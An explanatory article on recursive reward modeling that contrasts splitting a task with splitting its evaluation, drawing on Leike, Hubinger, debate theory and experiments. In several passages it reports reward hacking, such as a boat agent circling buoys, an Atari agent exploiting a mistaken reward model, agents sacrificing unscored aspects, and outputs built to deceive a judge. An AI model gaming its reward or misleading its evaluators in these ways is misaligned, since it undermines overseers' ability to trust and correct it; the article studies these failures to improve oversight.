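# Evaluation decomposition and task decomposition in recursive reward modeling

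## How recursive reward modeling works

Recursive reward modeling is a proposed way of training an AI system on work whose results people cannot judge by themselves. A person still judges the results, but with help from other AI systems trained earlier on easier judging tasks. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (Leike, Krueger and colleagues, 2018) set out the method at DeepMind, an AI laboratory. Proposals of this kind all divide something into smaller pieces, either the work itself or the judging of it. Task decomposition means producing an output by splitting the work into smaller pieces, solving each and joining the results. Evaluation decomposition means judging a finished output through smaller judgements, regardless of how the output was produced. Leike, Krueger and colleagues say that recursive reward modeling needs only evaluation decomposition.

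### Reward modeling

The method builds on reinforcement learning, in which an AI system (the agent) takes actions, receives a number called a reward, and adjusts its behaviour to collect more of it. The rules of a board game supply the reward, but tasks like answering email or running a company have no built-in reward, and a crude substitute can reward the wrong behaviour. Jan Leike, the first author of the 2018 paper, gave an example in a Future of Life Institute podcast interview, *On DeepMind, AI Safety, and Recursive Reward Modeling with Jan Leike* (2019). OpenAI had trained an agent to race a boat in a video game that awarded points for passing over buoys. The agent found a lagoon where the buoys kept reappearing, and circled there without finishing the race.

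Leike compared the circling boat with Move 37, a move that the Go program AlphaGo made against the champion Lee Sedol. No human player would have chosen Move 37, and it turned the game in AlphaGo's favour. A person would not have circled the boat either, but only AlphaGo's move served the goal. Training a system to copy human behaviour would rule out both, so designers need a way to convey the goal without prescribing the behaviour.

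Reward modeling does this in a loop:

1. The agent attempts the task and produces an output.
2. A person gives feedback on it, for instance a score, or a verdict on which of two attempts is better.
3. A separate model, the reward model, learns from this feedback to predict how the person would score an output.
4. Reinforcement learning trains the agent to earn high scores from the reward model.

All of this runs at the same time so that people can correct the reward model's errors as the agent exploits them. In the Atari game Hero, a player earns points for shooting spiders. Leike described an agent that stood close to a spider, started to shoot and then turned away, because the reward model wrongly predicted that the shot would hit. The agent could repeat this indefinitely without killing anything. A person who keeps watching can rate the behavior poorly, and the reward model is updated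 accordingly, whereas a frozen reward model would keep the error.

The person does not have to score every attempt, because the reward model scores attempts in their place. OpenAI trained the language model InstructGPT this way, using about 50,000 human comparisons for roughly 300,000 training episodes, according to Leike's later essay *Why I'm optimistic about our alignment approach*. The agent, not the person, has to work out which of its many actions led to a good result. The person only has to judge the result, so someone who cannot do a backflip can still watch a video and say whether the agent did one.

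### The recursive step

Reward modeling works poorly, though, when the person cannot tell a good result from a bad one. Leike and colleagues list several ways this can happen. The result may be extremely technical, like machine code, or highly complex, like a corporate network or a folded protein. It may have too many dimensions to survey, like the internal activations of a neural network. Its effects may be delayed, as when someone introduces a new gene into an ecosystem. Or it may be unfamiliar. In these cases the person's feedback is a poor guide to quality, and so is a reward model that predicts that feedback perfectly.

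Recursive reward modeling uses agents trained with reward modeling to help people evaluate other agents. In step 1, a person trains an agent $A_1$ with ordinary reward modeling, on a task whose results they can assess. In step $k$, the previous agent $A_{k-1}$ helps the person evaluate the outputs of the next agent, $A_k$. The person's assisted feedback trains a reward model, and the reward model's scores train $A_k$. Here $A_k$ is the main agent, which learns the hard task, and $A_{k-1}$ is a helper agent. The helper might supply background information, summarise a mass of data, interpret the internal workings of $A_k$, or solve a sub-problem that the person has split off.

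The paper illustrates this with an agent that is learning to write fantasy novels. Giving feedback takes a lot of time because someone has to read and judge each whole book. Helpers could summarize the plot, check the spelling and grammar, trace how the characters develop, and assess the flow of the prose. Each of these tasks is simpler than writing a novel because it concerns one aspect of the book, produces far less text, and is something most educated people could do. The person reads the helpers' output and scores the novel, and that score is used to train the novel-writing agent.

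The helpers in this example help evaluate the book and don't write any of its chapters. Leike and colleagues state that the task of $A_{k-1}$, assisting in the evaluation, differs from the task of $A_k$. The procedure would be the same whether the main agent drafted the book from front to back, started with the ending, or did something no human writer does.

Leike and colleagues suggest that in practice it might make more sense to train all the agents together than one after another, so that the helpers learn on the kind of output they will help evaluate. The agents could be copies of one model in different roles. As $k$ grows, the helpers take over more of the evaluation, and the person's contribution becomes coarser and more abstract. Leike and colleagues compare this to a company in which each manager evaluates only the people who report to them. The scheme depends on reliable helpers,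 just as a chief executive needs accurate reports from below to reward the right people.

### The assumption underneath

The helper's job should be easier than the main agent's under the paper's Assumption 2: for many tasks people want AI systems to do, evaluating a result is easier than producing it. "Easier" can mean less labour, fewer insights, or lower difficulty in the formal sense used in computer science. If the assumption holds, a person can train an agent to do something they could not do themselves, and each round of helping is easier than the round above it. Leike explained the second point in a later talk, *Scaling Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, saying that evaluating is easier than generating, assisting the evaluator is easier too, and that in turn makes the assistant easier to evaluate.

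The assumption that evaluation is easier than generation holds for many tasks, but not all. Leike and colleagues name yes-or-no questions as an exception, because a bare "yes" takes no effort to produce but checking it may require solving the whole problem. They think the assumption holds again if the user also asks for an explanation, since following an explanation is typically easier than finding one. Leike's later essay adds encryption and signatures as exceptions, noting that it is easy to sign your own name but hard to decide whether a squiggle is your signature. In support of the assumption, he points out that spectators can tell who is winning a match they could never play in, and that comparing smartphones is much easier than building a better one.

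He gives two caveats that matter for AI training. First, an output built to deceive the judge may be much harder to evaluate than an honest one. Second, people often evaluate things by trying them out, which is not always safe. If a piece of code might contain a trojan, a reviewer cannot safely test it by running it, and rewriting it from scratch could be less work than finding the hidden flaw. So the assumption looks weakest when the main agent is capable and has learned to exploit its judge.

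Even where Assumption 2 holds and evaluating an outcome is easier than producing it, the evaluation may still be too hard for a human. Judging a new protein might take a hundredth of the effort of designing it and still be beyond the human evaluator. Leike's essay gives the example of nutritional supplements, whose buyers cannot tell whether a pill contains what the label promises because testing it takes expensive laboratory equipment. Helper agents are meant to make such evaluations feasible, but a helper can take over part of an evaluation only if that part can be separated out and is easier than the whole. Recursive reward modeling therefore also requires some form of evaluation decomposition, which Assumption 2 does not guarantee.

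### The confusion with iterated amplification

People often describe a related scheme, iterated amplification, as splitting the task itself. OpenAI's *Learning complex goals with iterated amplification* (2018) presents it as specifying complicated goals "by demonstrating how to decompose a task into simpler sub-tasks". *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts* (Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei, 2018) gives the technical version. A person receives a question that is too hard for them and thinks of a useful subquestion, which a copy of the current AI model answers. After several rounds, the person composes an answer to the original question from the subanswers. The model is then trained on this answer, so that it learns to give it directly, and the improved model answers the subquestions for even harder questions. The scheme assumes that a person who cannot do the whole task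 can still identify its smaller components and do the smallest ones. OpenAI's example is defending a computer network, which a person could break into attacks on the servers, attacks on the routers, and the ways the two might interact.

The two schemes are closely related, and their labels do little to distinguish them. Leike and colleagues call recursive reward modeling an instance of iterated amplification, with reward modeling in place of imitation. Christiano and colleagues expect that many important applications of amplification would learn a reward function from the assisted person, and their one worked example from real life, a comparison of two designs for a transit system, is an evaluation. They also note that the finished model may solve problems holistically, since the decomposition serves only to generate training data. The important contrast is between recursive reward modeling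 and the question-answering version of amplification, which Leike and colleagues call "imitating expert reasoning". In that version, a person produces the training data by dividing the problem and assembling the answer. In recursive reward modeling, they write, users only have to evaluate outcomes, although the evaluation still relies on decomposition.

In a 2018 online forum discussion of the paper, one reader confused evaluation decomposition with task decomposition. The reader tried to fit the method to an agent that receives the question "what is 1+2+3+4?" and breaks it into 1+2, 3+4 and the sum of the two results, but could not see how this matched the paper's comparison with formulas of logic. Leike replied that the example sounded like imitating expert reasoning. He explained that the main agent in recursive reward modeling does not decompose tasks. It tries to achieve whatever objective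 the user intends, and a second agent helps the human evaluate the main agent's behaviour. He wrote, "Decomposition only happens on the evaluation", and gave the example of one agent that proposes a plan and another that names the plan's largest weakness.

In the reader's sum, the main agent may reach 10 by any method, such as adding from left to right or remembering the answer. A helper might then confirm for the judge that 1+2=3 and 3+4=7. Imitating expert reasoning uses the same small steps to produce the answer, whereas recursive reward modeling uses them to check an answer that already exists.

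### What the proposal amounts to so far

Leike and colleagues present all this as a research direction and stress that carrying it out would not guarantee well-behaved agents. A year later, in the Future of Life Institute interview, Leike said the recursive part was "only in the idea stage". He said researchers still needed to find out how well reward modeling works without recursion, and how errors accumulate when one imperfect model helps to train the next. He added that good test cases were hard to find, because a task has to be too difficult for a person to evaluate directly but easy enough for AI systems at the time to attempt. He is more hopeful in his later essay, which cites an experiment where a model that criticised answers helped people find 50% more flaws than they found alone. He concedes there that the method "won’t scale indefinitely", but argues that it only has to scale far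 enough to supervise AI systems doing safety research.

According to a review published in September, *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (2026), it is too early to rank recursive reward modeling against its rivals for agents in real use. An experiment by Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, is more troubling for the basic idea. They collected 35,613 judgements from 416 people on safety-related questions, some with AI help and some without. One form of help split each question into subtasks and filled in answers where the model was confident. Groups of three raters with this help did slightly better overall, with 64.5% correct against 62.5% for unassisted groups. But on questions the model got wrong when working alone, the help lowered accuracy from 36.2% to 21.8%. The assisted groups' mistakes also overlapped more with the model's own, although a supervisor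 needs to catch the model's mistakes.

This study is not quite a test of recursive reward modeling, because the assistant was a general-purpose model that had not been trained with feedback on how well it helped. The authors also caution that they compared conditions without establishing cause and effect. Still, the study counts against the assumption that having a helper must make someone a better judge.

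The distinction between dividing a task and dividing its evaluation matters because people do not know how to divide many tasks. Few novelists, for example, could split the writing of a novel into separate assignments and be confident that the results would join into a good book. A training method that requires dividing the task is therefore limited to tasks that people already know how to organise. If dividing the evaluation is enough, the main agent can work in ways that nobody could plan in advance, and the method could extend to tasks that nobody knows how to divide. Whether it does depends on whether people can divide the evaluation of such work and learn enough from the parts to judge the whole.

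## What splitting the task requires and what splitting the judging requires

Let $x$ be an output of the main agent, such as a finished novel, and let $V(x)$ be its quality, meaning the verdict the user would reach with unlimited time and full understanding. A piece of work is within reach if a person or an agent from an earlier round of training can do it reliably.

Task decomposition requires subtasks $t_1, \dots, t_n$ whose solutions $y_1, \dots, y_n$ join into a good output $x = J(y_1, \dots, y_n)$. Each subtask and the joining procedure $J$ must be within reach. Evaluation decomposition requires partial judgements $s_1(x), \dots, s_n(x)$, each within reach, that together let a person determine $V(x)$. This requirement is weaker in the sense that it places no condition on how $x$ was produced.

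Logically, though, neither requirement implies the other. Task decomposition needs only one way to produce one good output, whereas evaluation decomposition must correctly judge every output the main agent might submit during training, including bad ones that look good. Leike's signature example is a hard case for evaluation decomposition, because an ordinary clerk has no list of small checks that would expose a good forgery.

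### Separable judgement and assisted overall judgement

The definition leaves open how a person gets from the partial judgements to the verdict. In its strict form, separable judgement, the verdict is a fixed function of the partial scores:

$$V(x) = f(s_1(x), \dots, s_n(x))$$

Someone chooses $f$ before seeing $x$. It might be a weighted sum, or a rule that fails the output if any score is too low. In the loose form, assisted overall judgement, a person still judges the whole:

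$$V(x) \approx h(x, s_1(x), \dots, s_n(x))$$

Here $h$ is the judgement of someone who sees both the output and the helpers' findings, and who may give a finding great weight in one case and ignore it in the next. A judgement is instead separable if someone who has never seen the output can reliably name the right verdict from the partial scores.

The 2018 paper supports both readings. Leike and colleagues write that users should assign simpler evaluation tasks to the previous agent and "combine the result into an aggregated evaluation", which sounds like $f$. But in their description of the training procedure, the helper only assists the user, who then gives the feedback. In their example about a novel, they call the helper's work "auxiliary input", which sounds like $h$.

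Leike's own illustrations vary in the same way. In slides for a talk, Leike (2019) showed a research paper beside a checklist: well-written, novel, experiments correct, proofs correct. Three items were marked "yes" and one "N/A", and the result was a single thumbs-up. That looks like separable judgement, although the list ended in an ellipsis. In his Future of Life Institute interview, he imagined an amateur trying to tell whether a chess position is checkmate while a helper colours the squares under threat. The colours make the question easier, but the amateur still has to look at the board, because the defender might be able to block the attack or capture the attacking piece.

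Much of the later argument depends on which form is meant. Separable judgement can be audited piece by piece, but a rule fixed in advance will miss problems its designer did not foresee, including parts that work alone but clash together. Assisted overall judgement applies to far more tasks. Its weakness is $h$, because a person still makes the final judgement, and the method is meant for outputs that people judge badly.

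### A round trip through eight towns

Leike and colleagues illustrate the gap between finding a solution and checking one with the Hamiltonian cycle problem, in which the task is to find a round trip that visits every town on a road map exactly once. Known methods can take exponentially long to find such a trip on the worst maps, but checking a proposed trip is quick. A small map also shows why splitting the search can fail.

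Take eight towns in two districts.

- The first district has towns A, B, C and D, with roads A–B, B–C, C–D, D–A and A–C.
- The second district has towns E, F, G and H, with roads E–F, F–G, G–H and H–E.
- Two roads link the districts: B–E and D–H.

Suppose the main agent proposes the tour B–A–C–D–H–G–F–E–B. The judge can check it without knowing how the agent found it. The judge confirms that each town appears once before the return to B, then asks, for each of the eight steps, whether a road connects the two towns. All eight answers are yes, so the tour is valid. This is separable judgement with a very simple $f$, which passes the tour if every check passes.

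Splitting the search by district creates two subtasks, each of which is to find a round trip within one district. The only solutions are A–B–C–D–A in the first district and E–F–G–H–E in the second. To join these loops, a planner would remove one road from each and connect the loose ends with the two link roads. In the first district the loose ends would have to be B and D, the only towns with a road out, but there is no road between them to remove. Both subtask solutions are therefore correct but cannot be joined, although the map has a full tour. That tour uses the road A–C, which the first district's round trip leaves out.

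The planner could split the task better by asking for a route through the first district that starts at B and ends at D. But to write that subtask, the planner must already know how the full tour crosses between the districts. The crossings are obvious with two link roads, but with hundreds there are far too many possible crossing patterns to try them all.

The example makes evaluation decomposition look better than it is in one respect, because a tour is either valid or not and each missing road is a fault at a single point in the tour. If the user wanted the shortest tour, checking individual roads would not show that no shorter tour exists. The judge could still add up the lengths and say which of two tours is shorter, and such comparisons are enough for reward modeling.

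### Book summaries, where the work itself was divided

The best-known early experiment in this family split the task. In *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback*, Wu, Ouyang and colleagues (2021) trained versions of GPT-3 to summarise whole novels. A fixed algorithm cut each book into chunks. The model summarised each chunk, then summarised batches of those summaries, and so on until one summary covered the book. At each level, people wrote example summaries or chose the better of two, and the researchers trained a reward model on those choices.

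The people judging a higher-level summary compared it with the lower-level summaries that the model had received as input, so they did not need to have read the book. The team estimated that collecting the same data from people who had to read the entire book would have cost over 50 times as much per item.

For the final test, two people read each of 40 popular books published in 2020 and rated the summaries from 1 to 7. Just over 5% of the best model's summaries received a 6 and just over 15% received a 5, scores that human-written summaries sometimes received too. On average, the model's summaries were clearly worse than the human ones, and they often read like a list of events. Whole-book summaries were rated lower than any of the individual subtasks. This did not surprise Wu and colleagues, since errors from every level end up in the final summary.

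Some of the errors came from splitting the book. In one passage of *Pride and Prejudice*, a character asks the heroine for her hand. The rest of the chapter makes clear that he wants a dance, but the model was given only its chunk and wrote that he asked for "her hand in marriage". Wu and colleagues add that a detail in a mystery may only later prove important, and that a growing love or resentment may consist of hints too small for any chapter summary to include. They say task decomposition assumes the parts can be completed independently, which may not be true of summarising books.

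Wu and colleagues nonetheless describe their method as a form of recursive reward modeling, provided that the purpose of the lower-level summaries is to help people evaluate the higher-level ones. The lower-level summaries did help people do this, but they were also the only material from which the model wrote the next level, so the experiment is task decomposition as well. Wu and colleagues' own definition does not distinguish task decomposition from evaluation decomposition. It requires subtasks whose answers would help a person "provide a training signal for the parent task", and a training signal can be either a demonstration or an evaluation.

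With evaluation decomposition alone, the main agent could read the entire novel and write its summary however it liked, while only the judge relied on chapter summaries. The agent could see that the gentleman wants to dance, but the judge might mark its summary down because the helper's chapter summary mentions a marriage proposal. Letting the main agent read the whole novel removes one source of error from its output, but the same error can still affect the judging unless a helper returns to the passage and quotes it.

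### A plan and its largest weakness

Leike's example from the 2018 forum discussion can be written as a game between the agent that proposes a plan $x$ and a critic that names its largest weakness, $y$. The human decides whether $y$ really is a weakness and how serious it is, and judges the plan accordingly. Let $\varphi(x, y)$ mean that plan $x$ passes in spite of objection $y$. The proposing agent then needs a plan that makes this formula true:

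$$\exists x \, \forall y.\ \varphi(x, y)$$

In words: there is an $x$ such that for all $y$, $\varphi(x, y)$ holds. Some plan passes whatever objection anyone raises.

The human judges only one objection, so the "for all" needs explaining. It comes from the critic's incentive. The critic wins when the plan fails, so a perfect critic picks the objection that does the most damage, and a plan that survives this objection would survive every other one. Leike noted that real judgements need not be pass or fail. If $\varphi$ is a score instead, the critic looks for the $y$ that makes it lowest, and the proposer looks for the plan whose lowest score is highest:

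$$\max_x \min_y \varphi(x, y)$$

On the map of eight towns, the critic would point to one leg of the tour that has no road. The judge would then check only that pair of towns instead of all eight pairs.

The same human work trains both agents, because the person's verdict on the objection trains the critic and their verdict on the plan, given the objection, trains the proposer. A further agent can help when the objection is hard to judge, and each extra layer adds another quantifier to the formula. In the talk *Supervising AI on Hard Tasks*, Leike described these layers as levels. People can evaluate level-one work directly. Level-two work has no flaws that people could confirm once shown them. Nobody can refute level-three work with an argument that stands up at level two.

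The formula comes from complexity theory, which sorts problems by the time or memory a computer needs to solve them. *AI safety via debate* (2018) introduced the comparison in its proposal to have two AI systems argue in front of a human judge. It models the human as a polynomial-time algorithm, which means the running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size. A human who answers questions directly can solve the problems in the class P. If the human only has to check proposed answers, they can reach NP, which includes the Hamiltonian cycle problem. With many alternating rounds of claim and objection, they can reach PSPACE, the problems solvable with a polynomial amount of memory, regardless of time.

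Leike and colleagues find this encouraging for two reasons. Most computer scientists believe that P and NP differ, which supports the idea that checking is often easier than finding. Almost every formal statement that mathematicians care about also has a finite number of alternating quantifiers, which suggests that the method could cover a very wide range of tasks. The second inference is weaker than it looks, because it is easy to write "this is a good company strategy" in the form $\exists x \forall y.\ \varphi(x, y)$ but hard to find a $\varphi$ that a person can judge.

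Christiano raised a different problem in the same forum discussion, calling the analogy loose because real training does not find the optimal action at each step. In the formula, $y$ ranges over every possible objection, while a trained critic offers only the best objection it has learned to find. A plan that passes has therefore withstood only that critic's objections, and training rewards the proposer for finding plans whose faults the critic misses. If the usual beliefs about complexity classes are right, no critic of practical size could play perfectly on the hardest problems the theory covers.

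### Judging by criteria and judging by objections

The checklist for a research paper divides a judgement into criteria. Someone lists the aspects that matter, and a helper reports on each. The plan game divides a judgement into objections, and the critic may object to anything without working from a list.

A list of criteria has to be complete, because the main agent is not rewarded for doing well on anything the list leaves out. A critic can raise a fault that nobody thought to list, but this works only if every bad output has a local flaw, meaning a defect that someone can show by pointing to one part of the output or stating one objection to it. In the notation above, whenever $V(x)$ is low, there must be an objection $y$ that a person would accept on seeing it. The person must also be able to reject objections that are clever but wrong, so that good outputs are not judged to be bad.

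A missing road is a local flaw, and so is a bug that crashes a program on a particular input. A plan with forty small weaknesses is a harder case. It passes the game as Leike described it, because even its largest weakness is small, but a reasonable person might still reject it. The critic could object that there are forty weaknesses, but the judge would then have to look at all of them and decide what they add up to, which means judging the whole plan. A dull novel whose chapters are all competent has the same problem, and so may a long argument that is wrong somewhere when nobody can say where.

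Objections are also hard to reconcile with separable judgement. A rule such as "fail the plan if the human confirms a serious weakness" is strict in the sense that it is a fixed function. But deciding whether a weakness is serious still requires overall judgement, because how much it matters usually depends on the rest of the plan. In Leike's version, the human judges the plan itself in light of the weakness. The critic reduces how much the human has to notice, but the human still has to weigh what the critic finds.

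### Hubinger's comparison with amplification

Hubinger's *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* (2020) treats recursive reward modeling as a version of iterated amplification, as Leike and colleagues do. Imitative amplification and recursive reward modeling both start from an operation he writes as $\mathrm{Amp}(M)$, in which a human answers a question with access to a model $M$. Imitative amplification trains $M$ to copy the answers of $\mathrm{Amp}(M)$, while recursive reward modeling uses $\mathrm{Amp}(M)$ as the source of feedback. He says that Leike and colleagues' diagram and the amplification diagram show the same procedure if all the agents are successive versions of one model.

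Hubinger compares imitative amplification with recursive reward modeling by imagining training continued to its limit. Imitative amplification would approach an enormous tree of humans who consult one another. Hubinger thinks this tree could do anything people want from advanced AI, provided that a suitably trained human can always break a hard task into easier subtasks. It would fall short if some tasks need flashes of insight that no tree of humans can reproduce. In recursive reward modeling, the tree also contains models that have searched for high reward, so it "can consider ideas that no human would ever produce". The advantage of dividing only the judging therefore depends on how often task decomposition fails.

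Hubinger considers this freedom a danger as well. A tree of humans does what the humans in it do, but he finds it hard to predict what a tree of reward-seeking models would do, and he calls it "a very open question" whether such a tree would be aligned with human intentions. If the models have different objectives for the final output, they might compete for control of it. Leike drew the contrast with less alarm in his 2019 interview. He said that OpenAI and Ought, a research organisation, mostly worked on systems that answer questions by breaking hard reasoning into easier reasoning, while his team wanted to train agents that act in the world.

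Complexity theory has not settled which scheme is stronger. Hubinger's overview lists recursive reward modeling as reaching NP and a form of debate with cross-examination as reaching NEXP, a much larger class. In *Alignment proposals and complexity classes*, he put recursive reward modeling in the same class as ordinary debate and one version of imitative amplification. A follow-up, *Weak HCH accesses EXP*, gives that class as PSPACE and then raises the result for amplification to the larger class EXP. These results are lower bounds, so a better proof could raise a scheme's ranking. They also assume perfectly trained models, and Hubinger says the difference between NP and NEXP may matter very little in practice.

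### Does the weaker requirement collapse into the stronger one?

If judging an output always amounted to redoing the work or dividing it, evaluation decomposition would save nothing. Three arguments suggest that judging does amount to one or the other.

Some answers contain nothing for a judge to check. Suppose someone asks whether a large map has a tour that visits every city exactly once. If the main agent answers "yes", the judge can ask for the tour and check its roads. If the agent answers "no", there may be nothing to inspect, and the judge may have to repeat the whole search. Leike and colleagues propose asking for an explanation too, which helps but changes the task. The main agent must then also produce an argument that people can follow, and some correct answers may have no such argument of manageable length. For example, no known type of proof is short for every map without a tour.

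The plan game offers another way to check the "no". A helper who disagrees only has to produce a tour, which the human judge can check in minutes. But the recursion requires the helper's task to be easier than the main agent's, and searching for tours is harder than anything the main agent visibly did when it answered "no".

A more general worry is that helping to evaluate is also a task, which some agent has to learn. The output of judging a novel is a verdict, so anyone who divides that job into partial judgements and combines them with a fixed rule has decomposed a task. Separable judgement is thus a special case of task decomposition, and people must still know how to divide the work of judging in every field where they want to use the method. *Solving hard scientific problems usually requires compelling insights* makes the related argument that people decompose by default whenever they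 evaluate anything, so the proposal mainly has to explain how to decompose. Its author sees little progress on that.

This narrows the claim but doesn't refute it, because nobody has to divide the helpers' work any further. A helper that looks for bugs in a large program can use any method, as long as someone can confirm the bugs it reports. In the talk to researchers, Leike discussed a bug that only a complicated test case can reveal. People may be unable to evaluate the test case, so another helper has to look for faults in it. He added that these dependencies must not be circular. People must therefore be able to evaluate the output, then the help with evaluating it, and so on until they reach leaf judgements, which are simple enough to make reliably without AI help.

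Some evidence suggests that the first of these steps is manageable. In *Why I'm optimistic about our alignment approach*, Leike writes that the experiment with model-written criticisms made him think helping people evaluate is easier than he had expected. The gain surprised him because the model was not superhuman and the task, judging summaries, was not hard for people. In the talk he was more guarded, calling the effect at that stage fairly subtle. Since people could do the task unaided, the experiment also provides little evidence about helpers whose own reports are hard to check.

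A judge can check a claim in small steps only if the reasons for it also come in small steps. A mathematician may find a theorem through a hunch that nobody could have planned, but a referee accepts the theorem because the proof can be checked line by line. Separable judgement therefore requires the justification to be divisible, even when the discovery was not.

In *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (2023), one agent supplies a witness, meaning a piece of evidence such as a tour of the map, and the other disputes it. The protocol doesn't restrict how the first agent finds the witness, but it assumes a procedure for verifying witnesses step by step. The two agents narrow their dispute to a small part of that procedure, so a person has to read much less of the justification. For problems with a fixed right answer, the number of human judgements needed stays constant however many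 steps the full verification would take.

*Debate is efficient with your time* (2026) extends the result on the judge's effort by counting how many places in the debate transcript a judge has to look at. For every problem in a slightly enlarged version of PSPACE, this count grows only with the logarithm of the problem's size, so each doubling in size adds roughly the same number of places to check. Like the earlier theorems, this one concerns problems with a definite answer and debaters who argue as well as possible.

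This argument is the most serious of the three for work such as strategy and design. An experienced editor may recognise that a manuscript works but be unable to give reasons that a second person could check one by one. If the editor is right, the book is good and $V(x)$ is high, but no set of leaf judgements establishes this. Separable judgement fails for such a book, just as task decomposition fails for writing it. Assisted overall judgement can still work if the editor, or whoever else is judging, judges the whole book better with the helpers' findings than without them.

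## Dividing a judgement into smaller questions

Separable judgement and assisted overall judgement both start with someone choosing the smaller questions. In his Future of Life Institute interview, Leike described how he would choose them, using the example of an agent that designs computer chips.

### From a chip design to questions a person can answer

The agent hands over an enormous diagram of a chip. Leike said that even an expert in chip design could not understand all of it. But a person can know what they want from a chip without understanding the diagram. They might care how many calculations it performs per second and how hot it gets. Leike's procedure starts from there:

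1. The person asks what they care about in the result and how they would measure success. The answers become the evaluation criteria.
2. For each criterion, the person defines a new task, which is to help them evaluate that criterion. One helper might write a report on the chip's heat, and another might estimate how the finished chip would do on a standard speed test.
3. The person then asks how they would judge each helper's report.
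4. If they can judge the report directly, they stop there. Otherwise they split the judgement again.
5. Training runs in the opposite direction. The person trains the helpers at the bottom first, and moves up a level once those helpers work well.

Suppose the heat report is too technical for the person to judge. They might ask whether its power figures match those in the design, whether it covers the chip running at full load, and whether its conclusion follows from its numbers. The person can probably tell whether it covers full load by reading it. To compare the power figures, they may need another helper to find both sets and put them side by side for the person to check.

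The person at the top reads the reports on speed, heat and the other items on the list, and turns them into feedback on the design. Consulting all the helpers and people about every design would take far too long, so Leike would train one reward model to predict what the whole tree of helpers and people would conclude. The main agent would learn from the reward model's scores.

The tree can grow quickly. If every judgement splits into five smaller questions, three rounds of splitting produce 125 at the bottom, and five rounds produce 3,125.

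### Who writes the questions

The interviewer asked Leike whether anyone could keep producing such divisions as tasks got harder. Leike pictured a human expert who knows what matters in the task "essentially" hardcoding them. He guessed that this would cover many tasks with three to five levels of recursion. Eventually, he expected, tasks would be so far beyond people that nobody would know how to break down the evaluation. He would then train an agent to propose divisions and have a person judge whether each proposal was good. He called this "very, very far future stuff", but thought recursive reward modeling should be able to handle it, since proposing a division is also a task that people do.

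Leike and colleagues had already suggested two ways to evaluate a proposed division of a judgement. In one, an agent $A_2$ proposes the division and another agent, $A_1$, criticises it by naming aspects it leaves out. In the other, feedback on the division comes from later real-world outcomes.

The first suggestion applies the game of plans and weaknesses to a list of questions. An omission is a local flaw in the list, and people can often recognise one that they would not have noticed themselves. For example, someone who forgot to ask how long the chip will last will recognise the omission when a critic mentions durability. But the critic has to think of the omission first, and the person has to decide which omissions matter, because a critic can always find something else to add.

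People can judge the division by its results even if nobody has thought of the missing question. If chips that passed every check start failing after a month, people learn that the checks missed something, but they learn it late. Some failures are too serious to wait for, and delayed effects were one of the reasons Leike and colleagues gave for needing helpers.

### Aspects missing from the list

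Leike and colleagues write that the decomposition "needs to be exhaustive". They warn that if the evaluation neglects an aspect of the outcome, the new agent might push that aspect in an arbitrary and possibly bad direction.

A small calculation shows how this can happen. Suppose the chip-designing agent has 36 units of effort to divide among speed, cooling, low cost and durability. Spending $e$ units on an aspect earns $\sqrt{e}$ points, so each further unit helps less than the one before. The person values all four aspects equally but forgets to put durability on the list. The true value $V$ and the score $S$ are then:

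$$V = \sqrt{e_1} + \sqrt{e_2} + \sqrt{e_3} + \sqrt{e_4}, \qquad S = \sqrt{e_1} + \sqrt{e_2} + \sqrt{e_3}$$

Here $e_4$ is the effort spent on durability. The best design spends 9 units on each aspect. An agent that maximises $S$ will instead keep taking effort away from durability until none is left:

| Effort on each scored aspect | Effort on durability | Score $S$ | True value $V$ |
|---|---|---|---|
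| 9 | 9 | 9.0 | 12.0 |
| 10 | 6 | 9.5 | 11.9 |
| 11 | 3 | 9.9 | 11.7 |
| 12 | 0 | 10.4 | 10.4 |

The score rises by 0.4 to 0.5 at every step, so someone watching it would see steady progress. The true value hardly changes at first, then drops by 1.3 in the last step. A real agent would start much worse than the first row, wasting much of its effort, so early training would probably raise both the score and the true value. That makes the problem harder to notice, because the score would have been a good guide until then.

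If the list in this model covers $k$ of the $n$ aspects that matter, the agent ends up with a fraction $\sqrt{k/n}$ of the best possible value, which is 87% for three aspects out of four and 95% for nine out of ten. These losses are fairly small because the model assumes that the other aspects keep their value when one of them falls to zero. If a chip with no durability fails in its first week, its speed is worth nothing, and leaving durability off the list loses all of the value.

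Durability falls in this example because effort goes into the scored aspects instead. An unlisted aspect could also improve, if the changes that raise the score happen to help it. The person has no control over whether it improves or gets worse.

In a 2018 Atari experiment, Ibarz and colleagues froze a trained reward model and used it to train a new agent from scratch. A graph of the results, reproduced by Leike and colleagues, shows the reward model's score rising during training while the actual game score plummets. Leike and colleagues call this kind of exploitation possibly the greatest weakness of reward modeling.

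Continued human feedback can correct a reward model that mispredicts what people would say, but it cannot fix an incomplete list of questions. If the person's questions leave out durability, they will keep approving fragile chips, and the reward model will learn to predict that approval more accurately.

Assisted overall judgement, the loose form of evaluation decomposition, gives some protection against an incomplete list of questions, because a person who looks at the whole output might notice a problem the questions miss. This works better for a novel than for a chip. A judge can read any page of the novel but cannot read the chip diagram, so they know little about the design beyond what the helpers tell them. Even assisted overall judgement therefore depends more on a complete list of questions when the output is harder to understand.

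The demand also applies at every level of the tree. If nobody asks whether the heat report covers the chip at full load, the helper can earn a high score with a report on an idle chip. With five questions per judgement and three rounds of splitting, someone has to write 31 lists. If each list independently has a 95% chance of containing no serious omission, the chance that all 31 are free of serious omissions is about 20%.

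### Criteria written by a model

A rubric is a written list of criteria, often with weights, for scoring an output. *Self-Evaluating Recursive Agents* (Lyu, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested, among other things, how well a model writes its own rubrics. In this system, a parent agent splits the task itself into pieces and gives each piece to a child agent, another copy of the same model. The parent creates the pieces as it goes, so they usually have no answer key, and the system needs another way to judge what the child produces.

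The parent therefore writes a rubric before the child starts. It cannot change the rubric afterwards, so it cannot fit the criteria to whatever the child happened to do. When the child finishes, another copy of the model decides whether the child completed the piece at all, which gives $g = 1$ or $g = 0$. It also gives each criterion $j$ a mark $c_j$ between 0 and 1. The weights $w_j$ add up to 1, and the child's score is:

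$$s = g \sum_j w_j c_j$$

This is separable judgement, and the score becomes the child's reward in training.

Lyu and colleagues tested their method with a 4-billion-parameter model in two text-based environments, one about crafting items from recipes and the other about coordinating several agents in a shared world. They compared it with an earlier method that gives each child only a pass or fail. In the crafting environment, rubrics written by a model that had not been trained to write them raised the average success rate from 68.9% to 72.3%. In the coordination environment, the rate fell from 51.9% to 51.1%, a change smaller than the variation between repeated runs.

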